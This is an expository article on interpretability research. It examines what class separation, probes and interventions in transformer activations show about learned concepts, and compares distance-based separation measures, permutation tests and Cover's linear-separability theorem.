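# What similarity and class separation in neural activations show about learned concepts

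## Activations, classes and the claims made about them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Interpretability researchers study the numbers it computes along the way to find out how it arrives at its output. One standard experiment starts from a concept, meaning a property of inputs that people can label, such as truth, sentiment or topic. Researchers run inputs with each label through the network, record the numbers inside it, and measure whether inputs with the same label produce more similar numbers than inputs with different labels do. It is harder to determine how far a positive result supports the claim that the network has learned the concept, or the stronger claim that it understands the task in which the concept matters.

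Inputs that carry the same label form a class. People assign the labels, so a study of classes can only test distinctions that somebody has already drawn. It cannot test for concepts that a network uses but people have no name for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for such concepts in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research.

### How a transformer turns text into vectors

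Most recent work of this kind is on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. These starting vectors are called token embeddings. They then pass through a series of processing steps called layers, and depth is the number of layers passed so far. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

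A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the resulting running sum the residual stream, and describe it as a channel through which layers communicate: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. If $h_0$ is the embedding of a token, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the attention part and the MLP of layer $k$ add at that token's position, then after $\ell$ layers the stream holds

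$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k).$$

The formula leaves out some rescaling between steps. The embedding's contribution, $h_0$, stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a difference between two texts that shows up at layer 20 may have been there before layer 1.

An activation is the vector that a network computes for an input at a given layer and position. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and a residual stream 2,880 numbers wide. A film review of 200 tokens therefore produces 4,800 activations, one per token per layer, or nearly 14 million numbers.

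To compare reviews, researchers need a single vector per review at each layer, which they get by pooling the token activations. Many keep only the last token's activation. In a model that processes text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. Others average over all tokens. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that an average weights every token equally and so dilutes a signal present in only a few of them.

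The position of the signal within a text is not obvious in advance. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models collect information about sentiment partway through a text, at commas, full stops and certain nouns that have no sentiment of their own. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, compared six ways of pooling token activations to detect sentiment and found that using the last token was not consistently the best.

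*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of pooling rules, testing 19 of them on 17 concepts in three models. It scored each rule by the chance that a randomly chosen passage with the concept ranks above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing earns 0.5. The last token averaged 0.764 and the best rule averaged 0.780. Six concepts that were easy under nearly any rule narrowed this gap, which was 0.042 to 0.113 on concepts of middling difficulty. A weak result for a hard concept may therefore be partly due to the pooling rule.

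### The layer-by-layer study

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) gives a full example of the usual design. Henry takes two sets of texts, or classes, that contrast in one concept, such as positive and negative sentiment. The worked case has 250 matched pairs. Henry runs each text through the model and records the last token's activation at each layer. Class separation at a layer is the distance between the two classes' average activations, or centroids, divided by a measure of how widely activations scatter within each class. Plotting this value for each layer shows how separation changes with depth.

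In Pythia-1.4B, a small open research model, the curve for sentiment peaks at layer 10, about 42% of the way through the model. The curve for temporal order has two peaks, at layers 4 and 12. Henry drew such curves for seven concepts in 35 models and found that more than one peak is common. In plain language, Henry describes the curve as revealing where the model begins to "make up its mind" about a concept. This description claims much more than the curve measures, since Henry also states that the height of a peak does not measure causal importance and that the layers where the causal work happens do not coincide with the peak of separation.

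Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, studied only the final layer. They averaged the activations of 100 sentences per class and calculated the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them, where 1.0 means no separation. The ratio for sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare was 1.41 in gpt-oss-20b and 1.49 in BERT, an older language model.

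Class separation is a matter of degree, and it differs from linear separability. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, can divide them with each class wholly on its own side. Linearly separable classes can still have a low separation score. For example, two long, thin clouds of points might lie side by side like a pair of pencils. Their centroids are close together compared with the length of the clouds, so a centroid-based score is low, but a hyperplane fits between them without touching a point. Henry likewise cautions that two layers with equal separation scores can differ in how well any classifier could tell the classes apart.

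Besides measuring distances, researchers use probes and interventions. A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict the concept label from a frozen network's activations. The concept's decodability is the probe's accuracy on inputs outside its training set. In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network is running and observe the effect on the output.

### Four claims about a model and its film reviews

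Suppose a language model has to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". Researchers who have studied its activations might make any of four claims about it, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | What it says about the reviews | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Activations for positive and negative reviews lie apart | Distances within and between the classes |
| Decodability | A probe can tell the label of a new review from its activation | Probe accuracy on new reviews, against suitable controls |
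| Causal use | The model's answer depends on that information | Interventions on the activations |
| Task understanding | The model judges correctly where the wording points the wrong way | Answers to such reviews, plus interventions that show what drives them |

Separation is the easiest claim to establish, but it can come from the input words alone. Positive reviews contain "wonderful" and negative ones contain "dreadful", so the classes differ before the network processes them. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) measured how large this effect can be in mathematical texts, using a ranking score like Agarwal's. The average of the input embeddings, with no layer applied, separated concepts at 0.90 to 0.91, and the network's layers did less well than simple word statistics. The layers did add something, though, because the averaged activations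 still separated the concepts at 0.86 to 0.91 once the analysis took the embedding score into account. A curve that starts at layer 1 without an embedding baseline cannot distinguish the separation the layers added from the separation already present in the words.

A study of film reviews gives direct evidence of decodability. Di Palma and colleagues trained probes at every layer of three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on three collections of reviews. The best probes labelled about 90% of the test reviews correctly from activations in the middle layers. This is a stricter test than separation because the boundary has to work on reviews that weren't used to draw it. However, it doesn't show whether the model itself relies on the information. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain why with a minimal example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. If one part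 of a layer contains the information but everything downstream takes its input from the other part, a probe on the whole layer will succeed even though the output never depends on what the probe found.

Showing that a model uses a direction in its activations takes an intervention. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, estimated a single direction for pleasant versus unpleasant feeling from short stories about emotions, then removed it from the activations at every layer and token while three models classified one-sentence film reviews. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. All three models therefore depend on the direction, but to very different extents. Qwen3-8B dropped from 87.6% to 50.5%, which is about chance. Llama-3-8B still classified 82.5%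 of reviews correctly, so it must rely mostly on something else.

Tigges and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of text. They swapped the value along a sentiment direction between positive and negative inputs in Pythia-1.4B. The swap reversed the model's answer on every templated review ("I thought this movie was...") but on only 53.5% of phrases from real reviews. A claim that the model uses sentiment should therefore include how much and on which inputs.

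Even strong causal use of a representation does not show that a network understands the task. For example, a network could classify reviews by counting pleasant words, subtracting unpleasant ones, storing the total along one direction and answering from that total alone. Its classes would separate, since most positive reviews contain more pleasant words. A probe would predict the labels of new reviews with good accuracy, and removing the direction would reduce the network to guessing. All three of the weaker claims would be true of this network, but it would label "There is not a dull or wasted minute in it" as negative because it does not understand what a review says.

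Real models do better than the word counter, at least on simple cases. Tigges and colleagues examined 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail", in GPT-2 small. In the first layer, a word like "fail" registers as negative. By the tenth, its position along the sentiment direction had switched sides in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on how the direction was estimated. The layers in between therefore take the "never" into account. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is limited. The examples are few and short, none contains irony or faint praise, and the study measured an internal quantity, not how the model classifies a review.

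Li and colleagues would rather drop the word "understanding", calling the question of whether a network understands its input "a recipe for (ironically) misunderstandings". A narrower term, task understanding, is testable. It can be defined, without reference to distances between activations, as applying the right concept in the right way across cases where surface cues no longer predict the answer.

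### Two ways to go wrong

One error is to infer understanding from class separation. Papers rarely state this inference outright, but more often imply it in their framing. For example, Ponde and colleagues use activations to "test a model's understanding of the underlying task" by measuring distances between classes, a test that the word-counting network would pass.

The opposite error is to infer that the network has not learned a concept because its activations don't separate the classes. Barez and colleagues include two similar errors in their list of inappropriate uses of probing: claiming that a model uses a property because a probe can find it, and concluding that a property is absent because a probe scored badly.

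The hate-speech experiment by Ponde and colleagues shows how easy it is to make the second mistake. They compared 100 tweets labelled as hate speech with 100 labelled as free of it, all from the 2020 US presidential election. The separation ratio was 1.012 in both models, which means practically no separation, and putting an explicit instruction to classify before each tweet did not help. In an appendix, they conclude that the models' representations encode no concept-level distinction between the classes. In the main text, they say more cautiously that a lack of separation does not make classification impossible.

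Their data support only the careful version of the claim. They looked only at the final layer, whereas Di Palma and colleagues decoded sentiment best from the middle layers. They averaged over all tokens, which weakens a signal carried by one or two words. They measured distances, histograms and covariances but trained no probe, so they could have missed a boundary that a probe might find. Their labels are also open to question. One of the three tweets they print as examples of hate speech is "Worship of dictator trump", which many readers would call a political jibe. A model could represent hatred well even if its activations didn't separate according to labels like that.

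## How similarity within and between classes is measured

Ponde and colleagues found a ratio of 1.012 for hate speech, where 1.0 means no separation. A classifier can tell two classes apart almost perfectly even at a ratio that close to 1, so this result alone does not show that the classes are inseparable. Because the common measures of class separation respond to different properties of the activations, one measure can come out close to "no separation" and another close to "complete separation" on the same data.

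### Average distances and their ratio

There are two usual ways to compare a pair of activations, $x$ and $y$. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, $\|x-y\|$, where the double bars stand for the length, or norm, of a vector. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between them:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. Stretching a vector does not change its cosine with any other vector, so cosine distance cannot detect a concept that a network encodes in the length of its activations. Euclidean distance can, but it also picks up differences in length that have nothing to do with the concept.

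Researchers average these distances over pairs of inputs from the same class ($\bar d_{\text{within}}$) and over pairs from different classes ($\bar d_{\text{between}}$), then divide the between-class average by the within-class average. The ratio has no units, so multiplying every activation by ten leaves it unchanged. But every dimension contributes to it, even those along which the classes don't differ.

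Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, used a version with fixed endpoints, the class separation index:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here the distances are cosine distances, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs, same class or not. $R^2$ is 0 if inputs of one class lie as far apart as inputs in general, and 1 if the activations within each class all point in the same direction. If every activation is scaled to length 1, $R^2$ is also the share of the total variance that lies between the class averages. Like the ratio, it counts all dimensions, and it does not depend on the activations' lengths.

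The choice of distance can considerably affect how much the index differs between networks. Kornblith and colleagues calculated it for image classifiers trained with the standard loss and for others trained with label smoothing, which softens the target labels slightly. With cosine distance, the index was 0.349 for the standard loss and 0.420 for label smoothing. With Euclidean distance, the values were 0.337 and 0.366, so the gap shrank by more than half.

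### Two clouds in 1,000 dimensions

An artificial example shows why a ratio near 1 can be misleading. Suppose two classes each form a round, normally distributed cloud in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 along every dimension and centroids 6 apart. The difference between two random members of one class has a variance of 2 per dimension, so their squared distance is about 2,000 and their distance about 44.7. For members of different classes, the gap between the centroids adds $6^2 = 36$ to the squared distance, so the distance is about $\sqrt{2036}$, or 45.1. The ratio is 1.009. Distances vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about 1, so histograms of within-class and between-class distances would largely overlap.

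Yet the best linear classifier, which uses only an activation's position along the line through the two centroids, is right 99.9% of the time. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 along that line, and a boundary halfway between the centroids is 3 standard deviations from each, so 99.87% of each class falls on its own side. The other 999 dimensions contain no information about the class but make up nearly all of the distance between any two points.

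Ponde and colleagues' 1.012 was a ratio of cosine distances. The same ratio for the clouds, measured from the midpoint between the centroids, is 1.018, which is not much higher. The ratio therefore can't be used to tell whether a classifier would succeed on the tweets. The result for the clouds doesn't show that one would, because real activations do not form round clouds.

### Measures built from centroids and scatter

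The separation score that Henry plots against depth has the same weakness. In full, the score at layer $l$ is

$$S(l)=\frac{\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B\right)}}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centroids of the two classes. $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are their covariance matrices, which record how much a class varies along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The trace, tr, adds up the variances over all dimensions. For the two clouds, $S$ is $6/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.19. The denominator contains the spread in every direction, although only the spread across the boundary matters to a classifier. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) uses a close relative, the within-class variance divided by the squared distance between centroids, which for two classes is $1/S^2$.

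To take direction into account, a measure needs more than the trace. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, split the total covariance of the activations into two scatter matrices. The within-class matrix $\Sigma_W$ averages the spread of inputs around their own centroid, and the between-class matrix $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the centroids around the overall mean $\mu_G$:

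$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname{Ave}\,(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname{Ave}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$$

Here $h$ is an activation and $\mu_c$ the centroid of its class. Fisher's criterion, a standard tool of statistics, uses the within-class matrix to score a single direction $w$:

$$J(w)=\frac{\left(w\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B)\right)^2}{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w}$$

The numerator is the squared gap between the centroids along $w$, and the denominator is the within-class variance along $w$. The largest value over all directions is the square of the Mahalanobis distance between the centroids:

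$$M=\sqrt{(\mu_A-\mu_B)^\top\,\Sigma_W^{-1}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)}$$

For the two clouds, $M$ is 6 and the best $J$ is 36. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, $M$ determines the best possible accuracy, because the ideal boundary lies $M/2$ standard deviations from each centroid. The Mahalanobis distance is also high for long, thin clouds that lie side by side, where $S$ is low.

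The Mahalanobis distance is hard to estimate in high dimensions because its formula requires the inverse of a covariance matrix, and a covariance matrix for 1,000 dimensions has 500,500 separate entries to estimate. Henry avoids the Mahalanobis distance for this reason. Ponde and colleagues had 100 sentences per class in the 2,880 dimensions of gpt-oss-20b. A covariance matrix estimated from 100 points shows variance in at most 99 directions. The class seems not to vary in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 2,781, so the matrix has no inverse. One remedy, called shrinkage, mixes the estimate with a covariance matrix that has equal variance in every direction. Another is to reduce the number of dimensions first, as Ponde and colleagues did when they compared the covariances of their classes in 50 dimensions. They used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions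 with the most variance, but the classes may differ along other directions.

Papyan and colleagues needed a measure for networks that keep training long after they classify every training image correctly. In such networks the variation within each class shrinks towards zero, which is part of what they call neural collapse. The measure is

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)}{C}$$

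where $C$ is the number of classes and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions along which the centroids differ. Zero means complete collapse. Each centroid of the two clouds lies 3 from the overall mean, so $\Sigma_B$ has a variance of 9 along the line between them, and the trace comes to $(1/9)/2$, or about 0.06. That is close to complete collapse, while $R^2$ for the same clouds is 0.009, or almost no separation. The trace leaves out all variation in directions where the centroids coincide, and the index includes it. The trace has a blind spot of its own, though. If one of the two pencils slides forward along the other, the line between the centroids runs partly along their length. The trace then rises, even though a flat boundary still fits between them.

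Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, took another route with their generalized discrimination value, or GDV. They first rescale every dimension separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by twice its standard deviation. They then compute average Euclidean distances and take a difference instead of a ratio:

$$\mathrm{GDV}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\left(\bar d_{\text{within}}-\bar d_{\text{between}}\right)$$

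where $p$ is the number of dimensions. The GDV is about 0 for randomly shuffled labels and −1 for two equally large classes that have each shrunk to a point. The rescaling prevents a few large dimensions from dominating the result, but it also makes the result depend on how the classes line up with individual dimensions. If the difference between the two clouds is spread evenly over the 1,000 dimensions, the GDV is −0.006. If the whole difference lies along one dimension, the rescaling shrinks exactly that dimension and the GDV is −0.0006. The best classifier is right 99.9% of the time in both cases.

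Schilling and colleagues recommend the GDV for comparing layers of different widths and tasks with different numbers of classes. To show that width does not affect the value, they copied existing coordinates into new dimensions, which made the new dimensions as informative as the old ones. New dimensions of pure noise would pull the value towards 0. The number of classes also affects the value. With ten equally large classes, the GDV cannot fall below about −0.75, however tight the classes are.

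A much simpler approach, which requires no inverse matrix, is to check which centroid is nearest. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, measure the share of inputs whose nearest centroid at a given layer belongs to a different class from the one the network finally outputs. On the two clouds, the nearest centroid gives the right label 99.9% of the time, and still about 99% if researchers estimate the centroids from only 100 inputs per class. But this share stops changing once the classes are far enough apart, and the method can fail on the pencils. Since Ben-Shaul and Dekel compare the nearest centroid's class with the network's output, not the true label, a low mismatch may also mean that the centroids reproduce the network's mistakes.

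| Measure | Value for the two clouds | No separation | Complete separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between/within ratio (Euclidean) | 1.009 | 1 | No upper limit |
| Class separation index $R^2$ | 0.009 | 0 | 1 |
| Separation score $S$ | 0.19 | 0 | No upper limit |
| GDV, difference spread evenly | −0.006 | 0 | −1 |
| Neural-collapse trace | 0.06 | No upper limit | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 6 | 0 | No upper limit |
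| Nearest-centroid accuracy | 99.9% | 50% | 100% |

### Similarity between layers

Some studies plot "representation similarity" by layer without using any class labels. They compare one layer with another, which is a different question from how far apart two classes lie within a layer. The most common measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each layer, researchers subtract the mean activation and make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables for two layers, then

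$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

CKA between two layers is high if inputs that are close together at one layer are also close together at the other. Rotating a layer's activations or rescaling them uniformly does not change it, and the layers can have different widths.

*Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) proposes a simpler measure for transformers, the cosine between the same input's activations at two layers, averaged over inputs. This sample-wise cosine does change if one layer's activations are rotated. It makes sense only because the residual stream passes the same vector along from layer to layer.

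If layers 10 and 11 have a CKA of 0.99, layer 11 has changed little about how the inputs lie relative to each other. That score doesn't show whether the classes are well separated or mixed in those layers. CKA is still formally linked to the class separation measure $R^2$. Kornblith and colleagues point out that $R^2$ is equivalent to a form of CKA that compares a layer with the class labels instead of with a second layer.

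### Common offsets and dominating dimensions

A problem with raw cosines is that adding the same large vector to two vectors can make them look similar, even though the difference between them hasn't changed. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995. The Euclidean distance between them is still $\sqrt2$, but both now point in nearly the same direction from the origin.

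Transformer activations have a large common offset of this kind, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine between random pairs. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, found averages from 0.74 to 0.98 across the layers of three code models. They also divided the length of the average activation by the average length of an activation, which gave 0.85 to 0.99. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine is the square of this ratio, and their results roughly fit that ($0.85^2$ is 0.72, close to 0.74). A cosine of 0.9 between two positive film reviews is therefore uninformative without the cosine between random reviews for comparison.

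The usual remedy is centring, or subtracting the average activation from every activation. It works well when the offset is the main problem. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier evidence that token embeddings spread almost evenly in all directions around their own centre. But centring does not recover the cosine the vectors would have without the offset. In the small example, subtracting (10, 10) would bring the cosine back to 0, but a researcher who sees only the data would subtract the average of the two vectors, (10.5, 10.5). That leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), with a cosine of −1. A centred cosine describes two inputs relative to all the inputs in the study, so it depends on which inputs the study includes.

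Centring does not always improve a result. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) checked how well distances between a model's activations for 169 demographic groups matched survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group where it was tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375.

A large offset in the activations affects ratios of cosine distances less than raw cosines. It shrinks the distances within and between classes by about the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. In Kornblith and colleagues' standard networks, centring the activations changed $R^2$ only from 0.349 to 0.347. However, cosine distance almost removes any difference between classes that lies along the offset.

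A few very large dimensions are harder to deal with. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for four older language models with 768 dimensions. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied about 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed the largest dimension from the second-to-last layer of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones, and mostly different pairs of tokens counted as similar.

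These dimensions may have little to do with what the model is doing. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions hardly changed. The dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. If the positive reviews in a sample end in a full stop more often than the negative ones, the last-token activations might separate for that reason alone. The problem persists in newer designs. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the same kind of outlier formed there too.

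Centring does not help if the large dimensions also vary a lot, as they did in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Timkey and van Schijndel got better agreement with human judgements of word similarity by standardizing each dimension, which means centring it and dividing by its standard deviation. As with the GDV, the drawback is that if the classes differ mainly along one dimension, standardizing shrinks that dimension too.

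### Comparing one layer with another

Activations also get longer with depth. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) explains that each layer adds its output to the residual stream and nothing rescales the sum. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the length of the average activation rises from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2 and from 25 to 424 across those of Gemma-2. A raw Euclidean distance of 50 is therefore large in an early layer but small in a late one, and a plot of raw distances by depth will tend to rise regardless of how well the classes are separated.

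Raw cosines also change across layers for a related reason. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, a word's activation is typically about 0.8 times as far from the common centre as the centre is from the origin. In the last layer, it is 0.3 times as far. That change alone would raise the average cosine between unrelated words from about 0.6 to 0.9.

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* recommends angles over Euclidean distances because angles do not depend on vector length. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) correlated distances between activations with scores for how "evil" a model's behaviour was. For one Gemma3 model, the correlation was positive with Euclidean distance and negative with cosine distance. The activations varied little in angle and a lot in length, so Euclidean distance mostly measured differences in length. The choice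 can also affect comparisons across layers. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found that average cosine and the distance between nearest neighbours followed very different curves over depth.

Pooling has an effect at least as large. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten unrelated sentences through Mamba, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention. The average cosine similarity between sentences was 0.9999 for the final summary and 0.453 for the average of the token outputs. Averaging over tokens also lets text length affect the comparison. Diera and colleagues compared solutions to the same problems in different programming languages, with mean lengths from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. At some layers of Qwen2.5-Coder, the similarity between a language's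 programs and English descriptions had an absolute correlation of 0.96 with code length. They then compared only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

Small samples make classes look separated when they are not. Two random samples from the same cloud have different centroids, so $S$ comes out above zero. For independent inputs, its typical value is $\sqrt{2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs per class. This gives 0.45 with 10 inputs, 0.14 with 100 and 0.09 with 250. For the two clouds, whose true $S$ is 0.19, a sample of 100 per class would typically give 0.24. This chance value of $\sqrt{2/n}$ is the same at every layer within one study, but it makes studies with different sample sizes hard to compare.

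The between/within ratio has no such floor if it is calculated only from pairs of different inputs. If the within-class average also includes each input's zero distance to itself, two classes of 100 inputs drawn from the same distribution have an expected ratio of about 1.010, so a result of 1.012 is almost exactly what chance would produce.

### What a sound report of class separation includes

The standard way to check whether a separation could be due to chance is a label-shuffling test, or permutation test. Researchers compute the measure with the real labels, then reassign the labels at random and recompute it, perhaps 1,000 times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a separation at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The test automatically accounts for the small-sample floor because shuffling leaves the sample size, offset, large dimensions and pooling rule unchanged.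 When the texts come in matched pairs, labels should be swapped only within pairs. When a paper reports the layer with the highest separation, that separation should be compared with the highest across layers in each shuffle, because the best of 24 layers is more likely to show a large separation by chance than one layer chosen in advance.

Ponde and colleagues shuffled the labels 1,000 times to test the difference between the two classes' covariance matrices, not the distance ratio. For hate speech, the p-value was 0.025 in gpt-oss-20b and 0.130 in BERT. The gpt-oss-20b result is weak evidence that the activations do differ with the label, which fits badly with the conclusion in their appendix that the models encode no distinction between the classes. But even a low p-value would not show that the difference is about hatred. Shuffling breaks every link between labels and activations, including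 links through length, punctuation or topic, so researchers have to match the classes on those properties separately.

Reporting more than one measure is also useful. The depression study *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) tried four kinds of distance, each on raw and on length-normalized activations, at every layer of its model. It tested the groups of symptoms with PERMANOVA, a permutation test that works directly on a table of distances. A sensible minimum is one measure that averages over all dimensions, such as $S$ or the distance ratio, and one that depends on direction, such as nearest-centroid accuracy on new inputs or a Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage. If the two disagree, as they do for the clouds in 1,000 dimensions, the classes probably differ along a few directions among many. Comparing results with and without centring, and with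 standardized dimensions, shows whether they are due to an offset or a few large dimensions.

Every point on a separation curve needs a confidence interval. Two classes of 100 inputs each give 10,000 between-class distances, but these are far from independent because they come from only 200 inputs. An interval that treats them as independent will be much too narrow. Researchers can instead resample the inputs with replacement, recompute the whole curve each time and report the range that contains 95% of the results. They should leave out pairs of copies of the same input, because the zero distances make the classes look tighter than they are.

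## Theory and untrained networks: separation without a learned concept

Ponde and colleagues' 100 hateful tweets and 100 other tweets have a distance ratio close to 1, but a hyperplane in gpt-oss-20b's 2,880-dimensional activation space can almost certainly separate them without error. The same would be true if the labels were assigned at random, because so few points in so many dimensions can be linearly separated whether or not the network has learned anything.

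### How many labellings a hyperplane can separate

The exact count comes from a theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965. He had already proved it in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), where he credited versions of it to several others, going back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each one of two labels, which is possible in $2^N$ ways. Suppose that the points are in general position: no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on as far as the number of dimensions allows. The number of labellings that a hyperplane can separate is then

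$$D(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

wherever exactly the points lie. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the formula in this form, as an upper limit for points in any position. Cover's version counts only hyperplanes through the origin, for which the sum stops at $d-1$.

For four points in the plane, the formula gives $2(1+3+3)=14$ linearly separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two inseparable labellings give the inner point one label and the outer three the other.

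The proof adds points one at a time. A line can separate all eight labellings of three points. Each of these labellings extends to a fourth point in at least one way, because the separating line leaves the new point on one side or the other. It extends in both ways if a separating line can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. A line through the new point can turn but not shift, so it can produce only six of the eight labellings. Four points therefore have $8+6=14$ separable labellings, and the same step works in any number of dimensions.

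*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) points out that when there are no more points than dimensions, the sum equals $2^N$ and every labelling is separable. For 200 sentences in 2,880 dimensions, that means all $2^{200}$ labellings, or about $10^{60}$. This is possible because a hyperplane in that space has 2,881 adjustable numbers, while matching the labels of 200 points requires solving only 200 equations.

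Exactly half of all labellings are separable by a hyperplane through the origin when there are twice as many points as dimensions. A hyperplane that can lie anywhere has one more adjustable weight, so in 2,880 dimensions half are separable at 5,762 points. The separable fraction drops abruptly around that number, from about 99.98% at 5,500 points to about 0.1% at 6,000. Cover therefore proposed two points per adjustable weight as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

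Real activations may not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to data that lie on low-dimensional structures. Fewer labellings are then separable, and the capacity is twice the number of dimensions that the data span. If the data are made of several pieces, the piece with the smallest span sets the limit. If the 200 tweets lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, a random labelling would almost certainly not be separable. But the data must lie exactly on the low-dimensional structure. A little variation in other directions is enough to restore general position, although the boundary may then pass extremely close to the points.

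### What new inputs add

A probe that makes no errors on its training data is therefore weak evidence when there are fewer than about two examples per dimension, because it could have done the same with random labels. With 20,000 film reviews in 2,880 dimensions, perfect separation would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations. Most studies of classes use far fewer inputs, so they need to test the probe on inputs it was not trained on.

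Cover also studied whether separating a training set determines the class of a new point. The new point is ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it in one class and others put it in the other. With three training points in the plane, six of the eight labellings leave a fourth point ambiguous, the same six as in the proof above. With 200 training points in 2,880 dimensions, every labelling leaves a new point ambiguous. If the labels are random and there are many dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are twice as many training points as dimensions. With ten times as many training points as dimensions, about 11% of new points are still ambiguous.

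A probe trained on few examples can do well on new inputs only if the labels follow some pattern in the activations and the fitting procedure picks a boundary that fits that pattern. Cover left both factors out of the analysis but mentioned that real categories tend to cluster and that training procedures tend to place the boundary midway between them.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports probes that use the activations of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to predict its final answer to a multiple-choice question. A probe that combines information across tokens reached 87.98% accuracy on test questions. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached 28.24% at its best layer, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A linear probe that used one token at a time reached only 31.85%, so a researcher who tried only this probe might have concluded that the activations barely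 reflect the coming answer.

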